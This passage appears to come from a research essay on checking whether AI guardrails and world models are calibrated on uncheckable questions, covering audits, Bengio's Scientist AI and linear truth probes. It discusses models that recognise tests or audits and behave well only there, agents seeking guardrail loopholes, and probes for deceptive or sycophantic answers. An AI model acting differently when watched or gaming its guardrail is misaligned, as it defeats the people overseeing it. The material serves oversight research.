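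| Copies trained from different random starting points | Often disagree | Tend to agree | May agree or disagree |
| Same question with and without signs of a test | Similar answers | Similar answers, if the apparent checker is the same | Different answers |

The last two rows suggest tests that don't require the true answers. A developer could train five guardrails on the same data and see where their estimates differ, or ask one guardrail about the same change in a formal test and in an ordinary work message. But passing both tests is weak evidence of calibration, because a human simulator could easily pass them.

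The causes can also overlap. A model that has learned to predict its checker's opinion may change its answer when the prompt suggests a different checker, as the Qwen model did, and this change could look like test recognition.

### Questions whose answers the testers hold

Testers trying to detect a model that copies its checkers need questions that the checkers tend to get wrong but that the testers know the answers to. Suppose engineers prepare 400 changes to the grid software, run them all on a replica, and find that 100 cause an outage. They give the guardrail and a group of expert observers the same files, and tell both that a quarter of the changes cause outages.

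The observers consider 300 of the changes fairly safe and give them, on average, a 5% chance of causing an outage. In fact, 60 of the 300 (20%) cause one. A guardrail that copies the observers would also average 5% on these changes, while a calibrated one would average about 20%.

The testers have to look at all 300 changes, not only the 60 that the observers got wrong. All 60 caused outages, so any estimate below 100% from the guardrail would look too low, even if it was the correct probability given the evidence.

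Christiano and colleagues consider using cases like these for training. In their version, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer thinks of weaknesses 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that copied the observer would give wrong answers in training.

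But a reporter that simulated a more thorough person, who checked for all 100 weaknesses, would do as well as the direct translator. That reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. Christiano and colleagues then imagine that AI assistants teach the operator as much new science as possible. They conclude that the same problem could return, because a model might learn useful facts from data more efficiently than any assistant could discover and explain them to people.

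A guardrail that passes such a test is therefore not merely copying those observers, but it could still be copying someone as well informed as the testers. That may be reassuring enough if human experts could follow all of the guardrail's predictions.

Planted cases can also look artificial, which would help a model recognise the test. One alternative is to use old incidents that investigators eventually solved with a recovered log or a confession, and withhold that evidence from the model. These are real cases, so they look ordinary, but they leave out incidents that nobody solved.

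### Answers sealed until later

Testers can also record the model's answers before anyone involved in the test knows the truth. For example, an outside group could hold the results of an unpublished drug trial and release them only after the model has given its probabilities. This prevents the developers from adjusting the model to fit the results. But if the prompt makes it obvious that someone will release the results, the model can still treat the question as a test.

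A laboratory could avoid this by recording a model's answers to 5,000 questions that it never expects to settle. A few years later, it could look for questions that had been settled anyway, perhaps because a court released documents or a government opened an archive. Neither the model nor the laboratory would have had much reason to single out those questions when the model answered them. This is about as close as anyone can get to checking a question that seemed uncheckable.

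There would probably be few such questions. If 50 were settled and the model had given 80% to each claim, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. They also wouldn't be a random sample, since secrets that come out may differ from those that stay hidden.

### Random audits

A random audit avoids that problem by choosing answers by lottery and then paying whatever it costs to settle them. Suppose auditors count a failure whenever a model gives a claim at least a 99.9% probability and the claim is false. They draw 300 of these confident answers at random, investigate them all and find no failures. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of this result is

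(1 − r)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate were 1%, the chance of finding no failures in 300 audited answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, meaning that if it were 1% or higher, an audit of this size would find at least one failure at least about 95% of the time. When an audit finds no failures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers audited. With one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

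Even the result with no failures supports much less confidence than the model assigned. If a model assigns each of its claims a probability of at least 99.9%, at most 0.1% of them should be wrong, and supporting that figure would take about 3,000 audits without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the model can't distinguish audited questions from unaudited ones. If it can, and it answers audited questions perfectly but fails on 20% of the others, all 300 audits will be clean and the 1% limit will be far too low.

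Partial recognition weakens the audit too. If the model recognises a share d of the audited questions and never fails on those, the limit for its other answers becomes roughly

3 / [300 × (1 − d)]

If the model recognises 90% of the audited questions, only about 30 of the 300 are a real test, and the limit rises from 1% to 10%.

The best protection is to hold the lottery after the model has answered, so that nothing in a question can reveal whether auditors will pick it. The auditors must also keep the original answers to prevent anyone from revising them after the draw.

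An audit of this kind limits how often a model fails, but it could easily miss a few important failures. If five of 10,000 answers are failures and auditors check 300 at random, there is about an 86% chance that they will find none of the five. If each of those five could cause a disaster, a low overall failure rate is not enough to make the model safe. Auditors can check a larger share of the highest-stakes answers if they can identify them in advance.

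### Questions no audit can sample

Auditors can sample questions that go unchecked only because checking is expensive. They can also sample some counterfactual questions by changing what happens. For example, after the guardrail gives its estimates, grid operators could hold a lottery to let through one in 50 of the changes it would have blocked. Those changes would be a fair sample of all the changes it would have blocked. But 1,000 blocked changes would yield only 20 results. If each change had a 3% chance of causing an outage, there would be a 54% chance of seeing no outages in the sample. If each had a 10% chance, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing none.

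The operators can do this only if they can accept an outage. Nobody should release instructions for making a toxin to find out whether a 30% estimate of harm was right. Counterfactual questions about the past cannot be checked this way either, because no lottery can now change whether a bridge stayed open in 1990.

An audit of a model's claims about hidden intentions can miss errors if the auditors drop the claims they can't settle. No audit can settle a claim that has no determinate answer, and auditors may lack the evidence to settle others. Suppose they randomly draw 300 of the model's claims about what AI agents were trying to do, but find enough evidence to settle only 260. If they drop the other 40, their sample is no longer random, and the agents that hid their intentions best are probably among those they dropped. Even if the model was right about all 260, it could have been wrong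 about up to 40 of the 300, or 13%.

An audit would only seem to check the questions that the auditors themselves would get wrong. If they audited the vault by watching the camera footage, they would mark the human simulator right about the fake diamond and the direct translator wrong.

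## The argument that one inference procedure answers both kinds of question

Engineers often trust an instrument in places where nobody can check its readings. A temperature probe that agrees with other thermometers in a laboratory goes into a sealed furnace, and the operators act on its readings because heat changes the resistance of its wire in the same way in both places. A similar argument could support a world model's answers to questions that no audit can reach:

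1. The same process produces the model's checked and unchecked answers.
2. That process gives calibrated answers to the checked questions.
3. Nothing that affects how well the process works differs between the two kinds of question.

If all three premises are true, the unchecked answers are calibrated too. The model's record supports only the second premise, so defending the other two requires evidence about how the model works.

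Evidence about how a model works can change how much an observer should trust its unchecked claims, even when more checking can't. If an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be calibrated everywhere or to have only half of its unchecked 80% claims turn out true, the observer should give such a claim a probability of 65%. If a study of the model's workings raised the chance that it is calibrated everywhere to 90%, the claim's probability would rise to 77%.

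### Galileo's telescope

In August 1609 Galileo took a telescope up the bell tower of St Mark's in Venice and showed officials ships that would not be visible to the naked eye for at least two more hours. Anyone who doubted what they saw could check by waiting for the ships to come closer. The following January he pointed a better telescope at Jupiter and saw points of light beside it, which he took to be four moons, though nobody could go there to check.

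Galileo demonstrated the telescope in Bologna that April. Martin Horky, who was there, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that it worked wonderfully for objects on Earth but gave false images of the sky, where some single stars looked double.

Horky's complaint was reasonable at the time, because in Aristotle's physics the heavens were made of a different substance from the Earth and followed different laws. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *Against Method* (1975), added that people looking at a distant tower knew what towers looked like and could discount the blurs and coloured fringes, but they had no such knowledge of Jupiter. Philip Kitcher defended Galileo's reasoning in *Real Realism* (2001) as a strategy that scientists still use when they trust an instrument beyond the range where they can check it.

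Evidence about the first and third premises helped settle the dispute. If the telescope had been producing the points of light, they should have appeared beside other bright objects too, and they would hardly have kept regular periods around Jupiter. In 1611 Kepler published a theory of how lenses form images, in which the path of light through the glass depends on the angle at which it arrives, not on whether it came from a ship or a moon.

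Galileo also made mistakes about the sky with his telescope. In 1610 he reported that Saturn was three bodies in a row, because his telescope was too weak to show the ring that Christiaan Huygens described in 1659. The lenses bent light from Saturn the same way they bent light from a ship, but seeing the ring required finer detail. The same process can therefore be reliable on one question and unreliable on another, which is why the argument needs its third premise.

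The argument is harder to apply to a neural network. Galileo chose lenses that gave clear views of distant objects on Earth, much as developers choose models that do well on checked questions. There are few ways to grind a lens that shows ships clearly but adds false moons to Jupiter, whereas there are many more ways for a network with billions of parameters to do well on checked questions but badly on unchecked ones.

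### How the Scientist AI would learn about unobserved facts

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, contains a detailed version of this argument, although Bengio and colleagues don't set it out as three premises. The argument starts with the training data, which separate plain facts from records of who said what. For instance, a newspaper's report that a bridge is safe enters the data only as the fact that the newspaper printed it.

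A predictor trained only to reproduce these records might learn much about what people say but little about what is true, because plain facts are rare in the data outside science and mathematics. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever a record says someone claimed x, the truth of x must be one of the latent variables the system uses to explain the record. A component called the Explainer proposes other possible causes, such as the speaker's motives, and the predictor gives each one a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities according to how well they help explain the data. This trains the predictor to judge the truth of claims on every subject people write about.

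For example, suppose three laboratories each report that a compound is toxic, but nobody has released the measurements. Before the reports, the compound had a 20% chance of being toxic. If each laboratory independently reports toxicity for 60% of toxic compounds and 10% of harmless ones, the probability that this compound is toxic is now

0.2 × 0.6³ / (0.2 × 0.6³ + 0.8 × 0.1³) ≈ 98%

The predictor could learn the 60% and 10% figures from other compounds whose measurements are in its data. Checked claims would then help determine its answer about an unchecked one.

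But this works only if the laboratories are as reliable about this compound as about the measured ones. People may be less careful, or less honest, when they expect nobody to check. If laboratories report toxicity for 40% of harmless compounds in such cases, the probability that this compound is toxic is only 46%. A source can be selectively unreliable, just as a model can be selectively miscalibrated, and the predictor would have to infer the source's unreliability from indirect signs. This is especially worrying when AI agents describe their own intentions.

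### Mechanisms that the past and future share

Kepler's optics explained why a lens should treat light from a ship and light from a moon alike. The nearest equivalent in the Scientist AI is a requirement about causes. The system considers many possible causal models, each of which gives every variable a mechanism, meaning a rule that sets its value from its causes and some random noise. If f(y) is the mechanism for y, the requirement is:

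for every future variable y, there is a past variable y′ such that f(y) = f(y′)

Bengio and colleagues assume that causal laws stay the same over time. New data can change the predictor's estimate of which mechanism is correct, but the same mechanisms must apply to both the past and the future. This rules out laws that change on some future date, as in Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. LawZero gives Newton's f = ma as an example of a general principle that the predictor should learn.

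In the power grid example, a blocked change would have acted through much the same relays and cables as the changes that went ahead. A guardrail that has learned how those parts behave can estimate what the blocked change would have done, even though every change on its record had an estimate of 1% or less. What it has learned about the parts is a better reason to trust its 3% estimate for the blocked change than the record alone.

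The requirement connects the future to the past, but much of the past is unchecked too, including hidden causes that nobody observed. An agent's intention next year could meet the requirement by sharing a mechanism with an agent's intention last year, but the data would constrain that mechanism only through its visible effects. The requirement also helps little if a blocked change would have tripped a relay that has never tripped. The relay may follow a constant law, but the grid's records contain no evidence about what happens when it trips.

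### What the accuracy proof assumes

Even a well-designed target is useful only if the trained predictor gets close to it. Bengio and colleagues define a standard called epistemic caution, which concerns confident answers. For a chosen small number ρ, the predictor fails on a question in either of these cases:

- Its probability is above 1 − ρ/2, but the posterior is below 1 − ρ.
- Its probability is below ρ/2, but the posterior is above ρ.

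If ρ is 2%, a guardrail fails when its estimate of the risk of an outage is below 1% but the posterior probability is above 2%. The predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures among the questions people ask shrinks to zero as training continues. Epistemic caution is a weaker condition than calibration, since a predictor that answers 50% to every question never fails.

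According to Proposition 4.14, the Scientist AI becomes epistemically cautious with enough training. The proof relies on Assumption 4.13, that the share of questions on which the predictor differs from the posterior by more than a margin δ shrinks to zero during training, as does δ itself. Every failure of caution involves a difference of more than ρ/2. Once δ is smaller than ρ/2, all failures are among these questions, so the share of failures must also shrink to zero.

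The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on Assumption 4.13. That assumption covers the questions people will ask after training, including those about blocked actions and hidden intentions. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that the predictor will approach the posterior on unchecked questions, rather than deriving this from its success on checked ones.

The developers have a reason to assume that calibration carries over to uncheckable questions. The prior and the data determine the posterior for every question, whether or not anyone can observe the answer. The design requires a training objective that reaches zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question. Matching it on unchecked questions is then an optimisation problem that doesn't require the developers to know the true answers.

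This would be a strong reply if developers could build such an objective and minimise it completely. But the paper specifies what the objective must achieve without fully explaining how to build it, and calculating the exact posterior is generally impossible in practice. Training will also stop before the error reaches zero, and the remaining error could be concentrated in one subject. If one question in 1,000 concerns sabotage, a predictor could fail on all of those and still have an overall failure rate of only 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions.

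An AI agent that searches for actions its guardrail will approve could make those rare questions common. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that an agent trained separately from the guardrail might find such loopholes. He proposes training the two together and having the system estimate how much to trust its answers, so that it can reject questions on which it is unreliable. He said the mathematical guarantees don't depend on those estimates. Anyone who relied on the estimates for unchecked questions would need a separate reason to think they were accurate.

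### A definite claim about something nobody can observe

We may never learn whether an AI agent meant to cause an outage. But the prior, the data and Bayes' rule determine whether the posterior probability that it meant to is below 1%. That is a mathematical question, and someone with enough computing power could answer it.

Bengio and colleagues use this to extend their argument to unobservable claims. They argue that if training makes the predictor reliable on statements that follow from its data, the predictor should also become reliable on statements about the posterior. In a November 2025 talk, Bengio gave the example of replacing the claim that harm will occur with the claim that the probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95.

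The guardrail needs a safety margin to allow for the predictor's own error. If the limit is 1%, and the predictor is almost always within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior, the guardrail should allow only changes for which the predictor's estimate is below 0.7%. Someone would first have to establish the 0.3-point figure for the kind of question at issue.

Restating the question this way replaces one that evidence might never settle with one that takes an enormous amount of computation to answer. Researchers could check such statements in small simulated worlds where they can calculate the exact probabilities, as Dai and colleagues did. Nobody can do that calculation for a dataset the size of the internet, so there is still nothing to check the answers against. Even a perfect predictor of the posterior would show only how strongly the prior and the data support y, and y could still be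 true when they support it weakly.

### Three gaps between an answer and the truth

A predictor's answer can be misleading because the network is far from the posterior, because the posterior is far from the truth, or because the network interprets the question differently from the user. The paper treats these gaps differently:

| | Predictor to posterior | Posterior to truth | Wording to intended meaning |
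|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a failure | The posterior is 3%, but the network outputs 0.4% | The posterior is 3%, but such changes cause outages 40% of the time | The operators count a brief blackout as an outage, but the network doesn't |
| What the paper assumes | The network approaches the posterior on the questions people will ask | At least one available causal model is correct, and the data eventually reveal all that observable facts can reveal about causes | With enough data and computing, the network won't confidently rule out the intended meaning without good evidence |
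| What it proves | Given that assumption, unjustified confidence becomes rare | No general match with the truth; under its assumptions, the posterior approaches the one that unlimited data would give | Nothing; it gives informal arguments |
| What it leaves out | How much error remains after a given amount of training | Whether the actual data are enough to recognise a particular hazard | Test results from a working system |

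The assumption about the data helps little with unobservable claims. Suppose that in one causal model agents delete logs to save space, and in another they delete the same logs at the same times to hide mistakes. If the two models agree on everything observable, the odds between them will stay at their prior value however much data we collect, as with the two hypotheses about a model's unchecked answers.

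Fornasiere and colleagues explain that the Scientist AI would average the predictions of two theories that fit all past observations equally well. If one theory implies a 1% chance of hidden sabotage, the other implies 21%, and they have equal weight, the answer is 11%. This is a sensible response to the evidence, but if either theory is correct, the answer will be off by 10 percentage points in every such case.

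Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or the wrong class of models, and that their theorems don't establish whether it will identify the relevant hazards. They assume that a correct causal model is available, and defend this by noting that the system can express models in ordinary language, mathematics and code of any length. But the prior strongly favours short descriptions, so a long correct model may have little weight until there is enough evidence for it.

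### Whether the words keep their meaning

Bengio and colleagues argue that even if "the agent meant to cause an outage" never appears in the training data as an observed fact, the rest of the data indirectly fixes the meaning the network gives it. The same words appear in people's claims, in paraphrases and translations, and alongside statements that support or contradict them. A network that gave the sentence a different meaning would need a more complicated explanation for this evidence, and training should favour the simpler one.

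This is a good argument against an arbitrary change of meaning. It is weaker against a meaning that nearly always matches the intended one. For example, the human simulator would read "the agent meant to cause an outage" as "a careful investigator would conclude that the agent meant to cause an outage". When asked at the 2025 talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio chose this problem. He said he had arguments against such a drift in meaning but couldn't completely rule it out.

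Bengio and colleagues propose several tests for a working system:

- Ask whether a claim is true and whether people make it, and see whether the predictor keeps the two questions apart.
- Reword or translate a statement, and see whether its probability stays the same.
- Test whether the predictor handles contradictions and implications correctly.
- Ask factual questions on subjects where the training data consisted mostly of people's claims.

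The rewording and contradiction tests check coherence, so a predictor could pass them and still be wrong. The test on unfamiliar subjects could be more informative. For example, developers could remove every measurement of toxicity from the training data, leave in what people wrote about toxicity, and score the predictor on the missing measurements. A low calibration error would be direct evidence that the predictor can infer facts from claims on a subject where it has seen no facts. But some of the people who wrote those claims would have known the measurements, so the test would be weaker evidence about facts that none of the writers knew.

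Bengio also suggested checking whether the system's statements mean what they would mean to an ordinary language model. This could detect strange interpretations but could miss a mistaken one that both systems learned from human text.

### Whether one network is one procedure

Bayes' rule is the same calculation for every question, but a neural network that approximates it may work differently on different subjects. It could estimate the risk of a software change by following the change's effects, and judge an agent's motives by comparing the agent with characters in novels. These would be different processes even though they use the same parameters. The larger CALIBER model, for example, was well calibrated on maths and badly calibrated on obscure facts.

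Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger. They compare the network's direct answers to fast human intuition and say these may be incoherent or unreliable on unfamiliar questions. They think the system can improve on them by reasoning in explicit steps. The Explainer proposes statements that bear on the question, the predictor evaluates them, and the system averages the results over several sets of statements.

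Suppose the Explainer proposes that a blocked change would trip a certain relay. The predictor gives this a 5% chance. It estimates a 50% chance of an outage if the relay trips and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of an outage is then

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 3%

Engineers can check parts of this calculation even if they can't check the total. They can test the relay on a bench, and records from past storms may show how often the grid fails when the relay trips. They can also compare the 3% with the network's direct answer. If that answer was 0.4%, at least one of the two figures is wrong.

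Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the reasoning current models write out doesn't have to break down into valid steps. In the Scientist AI, training would penalise an argument whose steps didn't support its conclusion, because the probabilities would be inconsistent.

But the probabilities for the steps still come from the same network. If the true chance of tripping the relay were 20%, the total should have been about 10%, and the mistake could go unnoticed because the calculation would still be consistent. The Explainer might also fail to propose the relay at all. On a question about motives, the steps might be that the agent knew about a mistake and expected someone to read the log, which are also latent variables. Explicit reasoning therefore helps most when an unchecked question can be broken into questions that people can check.

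Bengio and colleagues concede that the network may also contain beliefs it can't express in language. They say their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### The separate argument for safety

The paper's main theorem is about safety, and it doesn't require the predictor to have reached the posterior. It limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an accepted amount:

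chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly.

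Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so does not directly favour dangerous predictors.

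They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But if 1% of predictors misread "harm" in the same way throughout, that 1% could make all 10,000 errors. The authors consider such a systematic misreading dangerous, but argue that it should be rare because it would tend to conflict with other evidence about what words mean. There is still a tension with the argument from a single procedure, because if one process produces all of a model's answers, the checked answers are better evidence about the rest, but a single mistake can also affect them all.

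The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, so a predictor can count as safe even if it overlooks a hazard that the data give no sign of. The paper leaves out harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation, so even a tiny C × R would not show that a guardrail's estimates are calibrated.

### Outside criticism and experiments

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the earlier version of the proposal, argues that conditional probabilities describe only associations, and that a system can't work out the correct causal model without causal assumptions or the ability to act. A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people usually use causal language correctly. The post's author answered that a system relying on that language would be an index of human knowledge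 and could not do science.

The 2026 paper answers part of this criticism. It uses explicit causal models in which causes can't come later than their effects, and the training data can include experiments that other people have run. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could also learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. But the paper acknowledges that some causal models can't be told apart. The criticism still applies where nobody has done the relevant experiment, because the answer may then depend on the prior probabilities of rival models.

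There is little experimental evidence so far. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page tests whether language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can tell when researchers have disturbed their internal activity. All the models could, often with perfect accuracy, but they were existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, and the study didn't test Scientist AI's calibration. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the formal case rests on assumptions and that the team has proposed experiments to test them.

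Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could experiment by training models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, or by fine-tuning existing models on the Scientist AI's objective and data. Fine-tuning is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantees. It would also start from a network that had already learned from text that didn't separate facts from claims, so success or failure would be weaker evidence about the full design.

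In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the system's main components at scale. Bengio hopes the experiments will show less deception without a loss of ability. Less deception would be useful, but the toxicity test would be more relevant to unchecked answers because it would measure calibration on a subject where the predictor had seen only claims.

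## What a model's internal states show about its judgements of truth

A model could answer checked and unchecked questions by the same process or by different ones, and its answers alone may not show which. Researchers can look for evidence in the model's internal activity, mainly with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses this activity to predict whether a statement is true or whether the model's answer is right.

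### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers.

To train a probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the final token, since those can reflect the whole statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average activations and then fit this formula:

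score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

probability that the statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Each h is an activation and each w is a weight. Training adjusts the weights to bring the probabilities closer to the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. With only two activations, 0.5 and −1, and weights of 2 and −1, the score would be 2 and the probability 88%. Together the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

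A confidence probe uses the same formula, but its labels record whether the model answered a question correctly. Researchers usually report the AUROC for both kinds of probe. It measures how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones, or right answers above wrong ones, but it doesn't measure calibration. A probe that gave 52% to every true statement and 51% to every false one would have a perfect AUROC of 1.

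### The search for a truth direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". It subtracts each group's average activations, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". It then looks for weights that give the two statements probabilities p and n with the lowest average value of

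(p + n − 1)² + min(p, n)²

The first term penalises incoherence and the second penalises hedging. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right an average of 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model stayed above 82%. The model's activations evidently still contained information about the right answers that its output no longer reflected.

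A probe that swapped true and false would fit the formula just as well, so the researchers chose the reading that was more accurate on the test set. Many other properties would also fit, such as whether a particular person would agree with a statement. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge. Something similar probably happened in the stress tests by Canavan and colleagues, where the labels matched political leaning more closely than accuracy.

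In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that directions in a model's internal states, trained on labelled facts, carried over to new topics and sentence structures. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann were more sceptical. They retested a method that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had used to classify true and false sentences, and found that it failed on sentences containing "not". A classifier that recognises "Paris is in France" as true, but not "Paris is not in Australia", has probably learned something other than truth. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reported a loss of accuracy of roughly 20% in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*.

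Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. They found one direction in a model's internal states that separates true sentences from false ones in general, and another along which the order of true and false reverses when a sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on sentences without "not" mixes the two directions. Poulis and colleagues found that the mix varies by layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences without "not" almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones, but in the middle layers it ranked them well.

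### Models trained to make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a probe could find the truth when a model's output was false. They fine-tuned eight base models, across 12 kinds of question, to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained Bob. In one task, the model had to say whether a sum was right. With Bob in the prompt, it learned to accept a sum only if the first digit of the answer was one too high, such as 37 + 15 = 62.

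They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The transferred probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions.

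Probes in the middle layers usually matched the truth, while those in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe works nearly as well as in the best layer. Applying this rule requires only Alice's answers, but the researchers' case for it rested partly on how probes did on Bob's questions, whose correct answers they knew.

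This is good evidence that a probe can sometimes track the truth on harder questions even when the model's output is false. But the same fine-tuning taught the models both Bob's errors and the right answers for Alice. A model whose mistakes arose in some other way might not represent the right answers as clearly.

### From one subject to another

Later studies tested how well probes trained on one set of questions work on others. Azizian and colleagues trained confidence probes on seven sets of questions, using three small models. The probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge, biology and maths. Two probes tended to do worse on each other's questions when their directions were less similar.

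Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded activations after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. They trained a confidence probe on trivia and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that saw only the text of the question. The AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the six models, were:

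| Test questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Simple sums | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| School maths problems in words | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The probe did well on four subjects it had never trained on, but did no better than guessing on the last, a set of maths problems. It never scored above about 0.60 on those problems with any of the six models. The first five rows alone would have given good reason to expect it to work on the sixth.

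Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained truth probes on five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics). A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But the probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, and did equally badly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

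A single probe trained on all these cases, including the lies, worked well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists but that narrow training often misses it. Azizian and colleagues found that training on six sets of questions did not produce a good probe for the seventh, and conclude that the directions are separate. The conclusions differ, but in both studies a probe worked well on a kind of question if its training included labelled examples of that kind. Nobody has such examples for uncheckable questions, though more varied training may still help. Poulis and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer.

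### From easy statements to hard ones

Poulis and colleagues kept the topic the same and increased the number of steps needed to judge a statement. A probe trained on statements about which country a city is in also worked on negated statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and". It did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities.

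Training on a harder task did not solve this. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained useful information about the longer lists that the first probe did not detect.

Arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on equations with two or three, but averaged 0.96 on the simple city statements. In this case, changing the difficulty mattered more than changing the subject. However, the harder statements were also longer, and none of the models had more than about 9 billion parameters.

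Mallen and colleagues may have got better easy-to-hard results because their hard questions often had the same form as the easy ones, with larger numbers or less populous cities. The questions in the later study required extra steps, as many questions about blocked actions or hidden motives probably would.

If a model can't work out an answer, its internal states may contain no sign of the error for a probe to detect. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a confidence probe missed errors caused by gaps in a model's abilities more often than near misses. A probe may therefore be least likely to detect errors on questions far beyond the model's abilities.

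### What else a probe could be tracking

A probe can use any property that separates the true statements in its training set from the false ones. People write that Paris is in France far more often than that it is in Australia, so a probe that detected what people commonly say would classify both statements correctly.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) shows how a truth direction can arise from text alone. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model that separates the two can better predict what comes next. A false claim that nearly all writers accepted would appear among true statements, so the model might represent it as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested something similar by training false facts into models. Afterwards, the models' activations for those facts resembled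 those for true statements more than those for false ones.

Statements people once believed can help separate truth from popular belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that the direction distinguishing an era's accepted falsehoods from its other falsehoods was almost unrelated to the truth direction. This suggests that the truth probe tracked more than whether anyone had believed a claim. But modern writers have corrected many old beliefs, so the test is weaker evidence about mistakes people still make.

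A probe may also track what the model is about to answer. If researchers train it only on questions that the model answers correctly, the right answer is always the model's answer, so the labels can't show which one the probe has learned. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends including examples in which the model deceives. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the model's choice. Both worked, but their predictions differed, which shows that activations can contain both kinds of information. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a truth probe's output moved with whichever answer the model kept.

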